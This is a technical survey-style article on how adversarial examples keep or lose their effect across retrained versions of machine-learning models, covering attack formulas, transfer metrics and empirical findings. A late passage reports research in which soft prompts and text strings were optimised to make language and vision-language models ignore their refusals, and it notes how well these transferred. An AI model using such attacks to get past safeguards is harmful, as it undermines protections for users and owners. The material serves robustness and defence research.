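# How quickly adversarial examples lose effect across retrained model versions

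## Adversarial examples, model versions, and how loss of effect is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. For example, changes to a photograph's pixels that are too small for a person to notice can make a program mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave these inputs their name and described what researchers now call transfer, in which an example computed on one model can also fool another.

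Most work on transfer assumes an attacker who cannot see the target model and builds a substitute for it. Another case arises because owners keep replacing their models. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of malware detection, where new threats appear so fast that owners have to retrain constantly. Anyone who stored inputs that fooled the old version then faces a similar but not identical model. How well the old attack still works should depend on what the two versions have in common, and the obvious candidates are their starting weights and training data.

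### From a classifier to an attack

A classifier is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights and written θ. It takes an input x (for an image, the list of all pixel values), returns one score per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ does on input x with correct label y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1.

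The gradient of the loss lists how quickly the loss changes with each quantity that is allowed to vary. During training, the program computes how the loss on a small batch of examples would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would change with each pixel. This input gradient, written ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel, which is positive where a brighter pixel would raise the loss and negative where it would lower it.

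Without a limit, the attacker could substitute a different picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε). For images, the common rule is that no pixel may change by more than ε. On the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 levels. Other domains need other units, such as the number of bytes an attacker has to change in a file, which *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that the real requirement for malware is that the altered program still works as malware, not that the change is small.

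The simplest gradient attack spends the whole budget in one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps the direction of each slope and discards its size, so every pixel moves up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. If the loss behaves linearly near x, no other change within the budget raises it more. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the damage through the linear case. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, pushing every input by ε in the direction of its weight shifts the score by ε·m·n. With ε = 0.03, m = 0.01 and the 150,528 values of a colour image 224 pixels square, the shift is about 45, although no value moves by more than 0.03. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

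Real networks are not straight lines, and the slope at the clean image soon goes out of date as the image moves. The iterated attack therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, projected gradient descent or PGD, one step reads:

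xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, smaller than ε, and Π is projection, which moves any pixel further than ε from its original value back to the limit. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the allowed region and repeat from many such points, since different starts can end at different adversarial examples. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe a version that starts from the clean image and moves each pixel by one level per step. Their rule for the number of steps gives 20 when the budget is 16 levels. Carlini and colleagues regard the two versions as nearly identical apart from the random start.

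Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, t. The attacker puts t in place of the correct label and reverses the sign, so that each step lowers the loss for t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. It matters a lot with a thousand classes, where a targeted attack is much less likely to transfer to another model by chance.

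In an older formulation, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen label, instead of fixing a budget. An input found that way lies only just past the boundary at which the model's answer changes, so a slight shift of that boundary in the next version could put it back on the correct side. An attack that keeps raising the loss after the answer has flipped leaves more room for such shifts. This is consistent with Carlini and colleagues' advice to test transfer with examples that the first model misclassifies with high confidence.

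### Access to the old version, none to the new

The attacker needs the model's weights to compute ∇ₓL. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker has white-box access to one model, called the source model or surrogate, and uses it to compute an example that is then given to another, called the target model. (An untargeted attack also has a target model, because the two uses of "target" are unrelated.) With retraining, the source is normally an earlier version, perhaps leaked or openly published, and the target is a later version whose weights the attacker has never seen.

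An attacker with several earlier versions can compute one example on all of them jointly, which is called a compound attack. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024) assumes such an attacker, with white-box access to versions 1 to i − 1 but none to version i. Whether following an old model's input gradient also increases the new model's loss depends on how closely the two models' input gradients align.

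### How a successor can differ from its predecessor

The smallest change a model's owner can make is to repeat the same training with a new random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* considers deploying such a retrained copy as perhaps the most obvious defence for a model whose weights are public. A new seed usually changes both the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Kurakin and colleagues changed both between their two copies of the same network. To find out which one matters, an experimenter has to fix one and vary the other.

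In a larger update, the owner may train from scratch on newer data, fine-tune a published pretrained model again, or continue training the model already in service. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) say that updates usually involve more expressive architectures, new training methods and additional data, and they study updates in which the new version must also recognise new classes. The owner may also leave the classifier unchanged and alter inputs before they reach it, for instance by resizing images or adding a purifier, a module that tries to remove adversarial changes.

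| Change in the successor | Keeps the starting weights? | Keeps the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed, training from scratch | No | Yes |
| New data, training from scratch | No | No, apart from any overlap |
| Fine-tuning again from the same pretrained base | Yes, those of the base | Pretraining data yes; fine-tuning data may differ |
| Further training of the predecessor | Yes, the predecessor's own final weights | Old data shaped those weights; the new steps may use old or new data |
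| Added classes | Only if training continues from the old model, and then with a larger output layer | Usually the old data plus examples of the new classes |
| New architecture | No, as a rule | Usually |
| New input processing | Yes, often with no change to the classifier at all | Yes |

Only some of these rows can separate the effect of shared weights from the effect of shared data. When two versions share only the data, as with a new seed, whatever carries over cannot come from shared starting weights. The opposite case is a pair that starts from identical weights and trains on data without overlap. Fine-tuning from a common base resembles that case but separates the effects less cleanly, because the base's weights come from pretraining data that both models therefore share. Szegedy and colleagues drew part of this distinction when they separated transfer between networks with different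 settings, including initial weights, from transfer between networks trained on disjoint halves of a dataset.

One way to separate such factors is to train many models and compare matched pairs. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, covering every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. Every ordered pair of different detectors gives one test of transfer, for 3,540 tests per attack. To isolate the effect of a shared design, they compared pairs that share a design with pairs that do not, holding each detector's pretraining and training data fixed, and averaged over all such comparisons. They did the same for the other factors. The detectors are not successive releases of one model, so the study measures how shared features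 affect transfer but does not track any model over time. The effect of shared pretraining is also hard to interpret, because two detectors with the same design and kind of pretraining probably started from identical weights, while two with different designs can share only the pretraining data.

### Counting success

Let f₁ be the earlier version and f₂ the later one. For a clean input x with correct label y, let x₁ be the adversarial example computed on f₁ and x₂ the one computed directly on f₂. The test has N inputs. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that fool a model, but published definitions differ on which inputs to count.

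Raw success takes all of them:

raw success = (number with f₂(x₁) ≠ y) / N

*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) computes its transfer success rate over the whole test set. This raw rate overstates the attack's effect because the new version misclassifies some inputs even without the attack, and the rate counts those errors as attack successes.

A narrower count admits only the inputs on which the attack worked in the first place:

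success among inputs that fooled the source = (number with f₁(x) = y, f₁(x₁) ≠ y and f₂(x₁) ≠ y) / (number with f₁(x) = y and f₁(x₁) ≠ y)

Kurakin and colleagues report both figures and connect them with two kinds of attacker. One tests each example on the source model and uses only those that work, while the other alters everything available and tries to cause as many errors as possible. Papers do not use the names of these measures consistently. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines "fooling rate" in its glossary as the share of images that the target model misclassifies, but its account of evaluation counts only examples that had already fooled the source model. Carlini and colleagues note that papers also disagree on whether the clean input must have been classified correctly.

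Neither figure distinguishes an attack that has gone stale from a new version that is harder to fool by any means. Retained success does, by dividing by what a fresh attack would achieve:

retained success = (number with f₂(x₁) ≠ y) / (number with f₂(x₂) ≠ y)

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use this ratio under the name of normalized transfer success. The remaining measure subtracts the errors that the new version makes anyway:

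success above the unattacked error = raw success − (number with f₂(x) ≠ y) / N

A hypothetical experiment shows how much these measures can differ. The old version labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack computed on it turns 800 of those 900 into errors. After retraining, the new version mislabels 100 of the 1,000 clean images and 400 of the 1,000 attacked ones. Of those 400 errors, 360 are among the 800 images that fooled the old version. A fresh attack computed on the new version makes it mislabel 800 of the 1,000.

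| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success above the unattacked error | 400/1,000 − 100/1,000 | 30% |
| Raw success | 400/1,000 | 40% |
| Success among inputs that fooled the source | 360/800 | 45% |
| Retained success | 400/800 | 50% |

The experiment is the same in every row. The same data could be reported as "half the attack survived" or "succeeds 30% of the time."

Mamede and colleagues count only images that the target classified correctly before the attack, so that detectors with different clean accuracy can be compared. If the old attack turned 310 of the new version's 900 correct answers wrong, their figure would be 34%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, requires that both models be right on the clean input and that the attack fool the source, and argues for a conditional probability over the joint one that some earlier work used.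 In the example, 360 of the 1,000 images fooled both versions, so the joint rate is 36%. If a weaker attack had fooled the old version on only 400 images and 180 of them carried over, the joint rate would drop to 18%, even though the conditional rate would still be 45%.

Retained success is probably the most informative of the four measures for studying how an attack fades, because it accounts for a new version that is harder to fool in general. Suppose the new version had been trained on adversarial examples, a common defence, and a direct attack fooled it on only 200 images while the old attack fooled it on 180. Raw success would have fallen to 18%, but retained success would be 90%, because the old attack would still work nearly as well as a direct one.

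The ratio depends on the strength of the fresh attack in the denominator. If that attack is weak, perhaps because the new version's gradients are uninformative, retained success is misleadingly high and can even exceed 100%. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that a transferred attack succeeds less often than a white-box one, and a ratio above one is a sign that this check has failed. The ratio also includes clean errors, which the new version makes without any attack, in both the numerator and the denominator. In the 1,000-image example, an old attack that had lost all effect would still be credited with the new version's 100 clean errors, giving a ratio of 100/800, or 12.5%. Subtracting those errors from both counts changes the 50% to 300/700, about 43%.

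An update also changes which clean inputs the model gets wrong. Angioni and colleagues use the established term negative flips for clean inputs that the old version classified correctly and the new one misclassifies. A new version with better average accuracy can still have many of them. Ricci and colleagues explain that adding classes makes the problem worse because the margin between the score of the correct class and its nearest rival tends to shrink, so a small shift of the boundary is enough to cause an error. A stored adversarial example built from a negative flip would count as a surviving attack even though the new version also misclassifies the clean original. Angioni and colleagues also define robustness negative flips. They recompute the attack on each version and count the inputs that withstood it before the update but no longer do. This count does not measure transfer because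 no old adversarial example is reused.

A large perturbation budget can inflate all of these measures. Wang and colleagues warn that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed across models only because it degrades the image, not because the models share a weakness. They use 4/255 as their main setting, add targeted attacks at the larger budget, and restrict some comparisons to inputs that every tested model answers correctly when clean. Random noise of the same size is another useful control, which Carlini and colleagues include in their checklist.

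All these counts are coarse because they depend on whether a label flipped. Gu and colleagues also describe a measure from earlier work that uses a loss function to score the change in the target's output. It divides the change under a transferred attack by the change under a white-box attack on the target itself. This ratio is a continuous counterpart to retained success, and it can show an attack weakening before any answer has changed back.

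### Which clock

There are at least three units of time for measuring how quickly an attack loses effect. The finest is the training step (one adjustment of the weights on one batch of data) or the epoch (one pass through the whole training set). In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019) in effect treat epochs as versions. They saved a model at the end of each of the three epochs before the last, tested attacks from those models on the final model, and compared the results with those of attacks from three models trained by the same method with other seeds. A coarser unit is the update from one version to the next, whatever happened in between. *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* uses this unit. The third is calendar time, which is what matters to someone with a file that evaded last month's malware detector.

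A half-life is a poor summary of how adversarial examples lose effect over training steps, because steps do not all change a model equally. The half-life formula, S(t) = S(0) · (1/2)^(t/h), gives success after time t for a half-life h. It assumes that each unit of time removes the same fraction of the remaining success, regardless of when measurement begins. Zheng and colleagues note that weights tend to change drastically in the early stages of training, so a thousand steps near the beginning can alter a model far more than a thousand near the end. The effect of a step also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move each time, and learning rates differ between studies.

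Counting in updates has a different problem when the owner retrains from scratch each time, using the same data and recipe but a new seed. Each version is then an independent draw from the same procedure, so the success rate of an attack computed on version 1 should, on average, drop once and then stay level. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time on version 1 and 60% on version 2, a half-life fitted to those two numbers is about 2.4 updates. It predicts 19% success after the fifth update, when the expected figure is still 60%. If the owner instead keeps training one model, the changes can accumulate from version to version.

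Even a success rate that falls steadily may not reach zero. The raw rate is unlikely to drop much below the new version's error rate on unattacked inputs, and data shared between versions may keep it well above that. A half-life therefore applies only to the attack, budget, measure and kind of update that produced it. A half-life stated in days also depends on the release schedule. An owner who ships a lightly fine-tuned model every week and one who retrains from scratch once a year could report the same half-life for quite different reasons.

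## Why an attack on one version works on the next

A short calculation shows how closely two versions' input gradients must align for an old attack to keep working.

### The angle between two gradients

Write ∇L₁ and ∇L₂ for the input gradients of the old and the new version at the same clean input. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, start from the approximation that a small change δ raises the new version's loss by about δ · ∇L₂, where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. They measure the size of δ by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker who knows only the old version and may move the input by a length ε does best by moving straight along ∇L₁:

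δ = ε · ∇L₁ / ‖∇L₁‖

The double bars stand for length. Putting this δ into the approximation gives

rise in the new version's loss = ε · ‖∇L₂‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they point in opposing directions. An attack computed directly on the new version has θ = 0 and raises the loss by ε · ‖∇L₂‖. Dividing the old attack's rise by the fresh attack's leaves only cos θ, which makes the cosine a rough counterpart of retained success, in units of loss rather than labels. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the fast gradient sign method, the formula changes slightly but the argument is the same.

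The length of the new version's input gradient, ‖∇L₂‖, affects old and new attacks equally. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularization (a training penalty that keeps the model simple) shortens input gradients, so a more heavily regularized successor should resist both kinds of attack better.

Whether the label flips also depends on the input's distance from the decision boundary. For a linear target model, the boundary is flat, and a step of length ε at an angle θ to the shortest path to the boundary moves the input ε · cos θ towards it. The old attack therefore transfers when ε · cos θ exceeds the input's distance from the boundary.

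Suppose that distance is 0.5 and the budget is 2. Any cosine above 0.25 is enough, so the new gradient can point up to 75 degrees away from the old one. (A budget of 2 is not extravagant. On a colour image 32 pixels square, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.)

If the two versions' gradients were unrelated, the attack would fall far short of the boundary. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022) calculates that two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. A step of length 2 in a random direction would then move the input about 0.036 towards the boundary, 7% of the way. The smallest angle among BenShmuel's 100,000 random pairs was 85.29 degrees, a cosine of about 0.08, which is only a third of what the attack needs.

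A larger budget lowers the cosine that the attack needs. The table keeps the distance at 0.5. Its last column comes from a lemma in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) that at most 1/c² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least c with a given gradient.

| Budget ε | Smallest cosine that reaches the boundary | Largest angle | Perpendicular directions that reach it |
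|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 60° | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75.5° | 16 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 82.8° | 64 |

Attacks with larger budgets should outlast more retraining. Suppose that the test inputs' distances to the decision boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an update turns the gradient by 60 degrees, which leaves a cosine of 0.5 between the old and new gradients. With a budget of 0.5, a fresh attack fools half the inputs and the old attack fools a quarter, so retained success is 50%. With a budget of 2, both attacks fool every input, and retained success is 100%. This assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the whole step, which is less likely for long steps and for models whose loss bends sharply.

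### How much two models share

Tramèr and colleagues used the lemma to look for many perpendicular attack directions at once on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, allowing changes of length 5. With a fully connected network (one in which each unit feeds every unit in the next layer) as the source, they found on average about 44 directions that fooled it, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper target network. The directions mark out a continuous region. A random mixture of them, scaled to length 5, fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89%.

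Convolutional networks, the usual design for images, shared far fewer dimensions. The search found about 15 directions on the source network, but only about two transferred to the target. Random mixtures of directions still fooled the target 63% of the time. The often-quoted figure of 25 shared dimensions comes from one pair of small networks on an easy task.

The same study measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different models. On average, moving a digit in an adversarial direction reached the source network's boundary after a distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary was 0.32 away from it. An attack with a budget of 5 moves the digit past both. When the target had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), the gap grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than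 to the data, even in random directions.

### Fragile features in the data

The best-known explanation for why models with different starting weights share a decision boundary is that they share training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, meaning that f helps predict the label. A useful feature is non-robust, or fragile, if an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation within the perturbation budget. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a classifier learns fragile features as readily as robust ones such as the shape of an ear.

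"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. The experiment used the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A targeted attack on an ordinary classifier pushed each image towards a different class, and the image was then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs marked as cats. A new network trained only on these images labelled 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class had a fixed wrong partner. Guessing would score 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns associated with the assigned class in ordinary photographs.

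Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features, which an attacker cannot easily reverse. Goh estimated that these traces could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the version with random labels. The objection is weaker for the version with fixed partners. In that version, the visible content of each image points to the wrong answer on the ordinary test set, so a network that relied on it would do worse.

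This account predicts that attacks will carry over between models that share no weights, provided that both learned from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the set with fixed partners, which they had built using a ResNet-50 (a common convolutional design with 50 layers). When the same designs were trained normally, the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that had learned most from this set. The correlation supports the account, but only modestly, because it rests on five designs.

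An attacker may not even need a source model. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of a handwritten 3 and of a 7, then shifted each test digit by a length of 4 in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The same method applied to Android apps, changing on average fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features, cut the accuracy of a linear malware detector to 65% and of a neural network to 72%, both from above 94%. Because the perturbation is computed from the data and not from any version's weights, it should keep its effect through retraining as long as the class averages don't change.

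Training on the same data does not guarantee transfer. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with the same 3s and 7s. Adversarial examples normally transferred between a linear model and a quadratic one (which can also use products of pairs of pixels) more than 60% of the time. The researchers then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and equal signs in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now predicted the label perfectly, but a linear model cannot compute a product. The quadratic model came to depend on this product, and changing the product's sign fooled it without fooling the linear model. The linear model's adversarial examples no longer fooled the quadratic model either, because the two models were vulnerable to changes in different features. Retraining the same architecture on similar data should rarely cause this loss of transfer, but changing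 the architecture makes it more likely.

### Alignment after one training step

BenShmuel measured the angle between two networks' attack directions after every training step and found that it shrinks almost at once. The fully connected networks started from different random weights and learned to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, taking the images in different orders. Their attack directions were nearly perpendicular before training, but the angle was below 40 degrees after one step on 128 images each, when both networks were still no better than chance, at 50% accuracy.

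The way a fully connected network learns may explain why attacks transfer between versions. Each unit in the first layer has one weight per pixel, and a training step changes these weights by a weighted sum of the images in the batch. Photographs have a lot in common, so these sums are similar for two networks even when their batches contain different pictures. The input gradient is itself a weighted sum of the first layer's weights, so if the step is large enough to outweigh the random starting weights, both networks' input gradients move towards the same patterns. BenShmuel found average angles of 73 to 76 degrees between the weight updates of two networks, compared with about 89 degrees for random vectors.

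The effect depends heavily on the size of the step. It was stronger with Adam, a training algorithm whose first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, than with plain gradient descent. In a longer experiment on aeroplanes and cars, learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001 gave about the same accuracy but very different angles between the attack directions at the end of training. BenShmuel suggests that early alignment has lasting effects. If so, training settings can change how well attacks survive a training run even when they barely change accuracy.

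BenShmuel converts every angle above 90 degrees to its supplement, so gradients pointing in nearly opposite directions also count as closely aligned. An attack would not transfer between two such models, because following one model's gradient would lower the other's loss. The measurements show that the gradients soon come to lie along a common line, even without shared weights, but do not give a transfer rate.

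A successor that starts from its predecessor's weights, or from the same pretrained base, already has this alignment because the two models' gradients are initially identical. Further training may keep both models in the same low-loss region of weight space.

### What an attack learns about one version only

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) challenged the features account early by constructing adversarial examples that fool one network but not others of the same design. The attack uses a source network and ten others, all ResNet18s trained from different random weights. Each step lowers the source's loss for the chosen wrong class and the other networks' loss for the correct class.

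| Targeted attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on the source | Success on a newly trained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 8/255 per pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's construction, 8/255 per pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary PGD, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's construction, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

The examples also failed to fool the new network in the last column, which was not one of the ten that the attack was designed not to fool. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with these images and found that the perturbations contained no patterns that hold for the data in general. A network trained on the images classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary PGD images.

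Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also thought the result supported their view, since the examples that did not transfer were also useless for learning. The two sides agree on the facts. For someone with a stored attack, the open question is how much of an ordinary attack comes from the data and how much from one set of weights.

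In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) explain why attacks transfer between networks that differ only in their random seed. They attacked a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 and kept only the successful examples. They then measured how far each one moved the average output of four copies trained from other seeds, as a fraction of the typical difference in output between clean images of the two classes concerned. They call an example largely an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot in one set of weights, if it moves the copies by less than a tenth of that difference.

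| Budget | Successful attacks that barely move the copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the smallest budget, most successful attacks are specific to the version they came from, while at 8/255 almost none are. Attacks with larger budgets therefore keep working longer for two reasons: they tolerate a larger change in the gradient's direction, and they can exploit features the versions share, which usually requires a larger perturbation than exploiting a blind spot. The 99.8% that remain at 8/255 are not a transfer rate, because the copies' average output may move without changing its label. Targeted attacks can succeed much less often, as with Nakkiran's 52.1% at the same budget.

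Crawford and colleagues also found that the loss around adversarial bugs has a narrow, steep minimum. Small random rotations, crops and colour shifts undid 86% of the examples they had built not to transfer, while 95% of ordinary PGD examples at 16/255 kept their wrong label under the same changes. An attacker could use these changes as a quick test of which stored examples will probably survive an update.

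An attack is optimized against a single source model, so it overfits to that model, much as a model can overfit to its training examples. Part of what the attack exploits is shared by any model trained on similar data, and part exists only in the source's weights. A targeted attack that lowers the source's loss for the wrong class therefore usually has a higher loss for that class on the successor. The owner can use this gap to filter out old attacks.

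Demontis and colleagues express this risk as the variance in the source model's loss at one attacked input when the model is trained many times, each time on a new sample from the same distribution. If the loss varies widely, the attack probably relies on a peculiarity of one training set and may fail even on the same kind of model trained on fresh data. Complex models vary more, so simpler ones typically make better sources. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) saw the same tendency on MNIST in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. One-step attacks computed on a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while those from a network with eight hidden layers fooled shallower ones only 29% to 31% of the time.

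Wu and colleagues trace the part of an attack that works only on the source model to noise in the source's gradient, which changes erratically from one point to the next. They add random noise to the image many times and average the resulting gradients, which cancels much of the erratic part. As they averaged over more samples, the cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the target's gradient rose, and so did the attack's success rate. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with pixel changes limited to 15 levels out of 255, averaging raised the success rate of attacks from DenseNet-121 on ResNet-152 from 50.1% to 80.6%. They also split one source's gradient into the averaged direction and the remainder. A small step in either direction changed the source's answer, but only the averaged direction changed the target's, and even a large step along the remainder had no effect on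 it.

Wu and colleagues also found that transfer is not symmetric. Iterated attacks from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13, an older design, 58.7% of the time, but attacks from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 only 15.9% of the time. They conclude that similar decision boundaries cannot fully explain transfer, because similarity is the same in both directions. The first-order formula allows for this asymmetry because, although the cosine is the same both ways, the gradient's length and the distance to the boundary depend on the target model, and the noise depends on the source model. Attacks from version 1 on version 2 may therefore stay effective for a longer or shorter time than attacks from version 2 on version 1.

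Adversarial training can make an old version a better source of attacks on the next one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 architectures with a perturbation budget of 16 levels and found that attacks computed on adversarially trained models transferred markedly better than those computed on models with standard training. This fits Crawford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training protects against bugs at small budgets, leaving an attacker with the features that other models share. However, at least one of the comparisons used only adversarially trained targets, so some of the advantage may come from similarity between source and target.

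How well an attack transfers also depends on the method. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) describes an attack in which a second neural network learns to produce the perturbations for a whole set of inputs. Trained against one ResNet, it reproduced 82% to 91% of that model's 2,336 errors on four other ResNets. A network that has to perturb many inputs is probably less able to exploit the model's quirks around any one of them, which may explain the result, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

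### Attacks on inputs and attacks on hidden layers

Everything so far concerns attacks that change the input. An attacker with white-box access can also alter the numbers inside the network, its hidden representation of the input, and such attacks fare very differently after retraining. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, show the difference with two networks that compute exactly the same function. Each turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and multiplies the list by a weight vector w to get its output:

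f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network outputs w · φ(x), and a second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so the two networks give the same output for every input, and an attack on the input has the same effect on both. An attack that adds δ to the hidden representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which generally differ.

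If Q is a random rotation, the damage to the second network divided by the damage to the first is the cosine of a random angle. This ratio averages zero and has a variance of 1/H, where H is the number of hidden dimensions. With 3,072 hidden dimensions, its typical size is 0.018, the same as for random directions in a small colour image. Two models can therefore agree on every input even though a hidden-layer attack on one does almost no damage to the other.

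Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that retrained networks are not exact copies in rotated coordinates, so they tested the theory on ten ResNet18 networks that differed only in random seed. They computed single perturbations meant to turn images of one CIFAR-10 class into another. Perturbations of the input worked about as well on the other networks as on the source, or slightly worse. Perturbations of hidden layers hardly transferred, apart from occasional successes at the first layer, where the networks' representations may not yet have diverged much. Raising the budget ε strengthened attacks on the source without improving transfer. The theory predicts this for hidden layers, since the ratio of damage does not depend on ε. The result also suggests a limit to how much a larger budget helps input attacks, but the smallest budget tested was 0.25, about eight times 8/255 if pixel values run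 from 0 to 1.

Language models gave a similar result. The attack was a soft prompt, a list of 80 learned vectors placed before the user's words to make the model comply with harmful requests. Soft prompts computed on one model almost never worked on independently developed models with the same hidden dimension. They did transfer among 13 variants of one Llama 3 model, which Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned on three datasets for up to 800 steps, saving copies along the way. The average cosine similarity between the variants' hidden representations was above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for the independent models.

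The coordinates of a hidden layer depend largely on the model's initial weights, and training on similar data did not align them across models. Whether a hidden-layer attack transfers between two models is therefore close to a test of whether they share weights. Stored soft prompts would probably stop working if the owner retrained the model from scratch, but would probably still work after light fine-tuning. Altered images or files can still work after either.

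Gupta and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. In these models, a small module called a projector converts the output of an image network into vectors for a language model. Text strings computed on two of the models to defeat their refusals worked on others up to 100% of the time, though on some not at all. Earlier researchers had found that images built for the same purpose did not transfer. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the projectors, which differ so much between models that an altered image acts as a change to the language model's hidden representation rather than its input. Perturbations computed directly on the projector's output vectors did transfer. If their explanation is right, retraining only the projector could disable stored image attacks while stored text attacks kept working.

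## Retraining on the same data with a new random seed

Two models that differ only in their random seed have the same architecture, training recipe and data but different starting weights. Measured transfer rates for adversarial examples between such models range from about 1% to nearly 100%. Most of that spread comes from the attack and the type of network, and very little from the choice of seeds.

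### Early measurements on images

Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3, a convolutional image classifier, from scratch on ImageNet. They altered 1,000 test images to fool one copy, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255, and then tested the altered images on the other copy. They ran the test in both directions, so the table gives ranges.

| Attack | Errors, attack computed on the model itself | Errors, attack computed on the other copy | Success among inputs that fooled the source |
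|---|---|---|---|
| One step (fast gradient sign method) | 65–66% | 52% | 56–58% |
| Iterated, away from the correct class | 78–79% | 50–51% | 41–46% |
| Iterated, towards the least likely class | 99–100% | 32–35% | 13–15% |

Inception v3 mislabelled about 22% of clean images in the same study. Subtracting those errors from both counts gives retained success rates of about 69% for the one-step attack, 50% for the iterated attack and 15% for the attack towards the least likely class.

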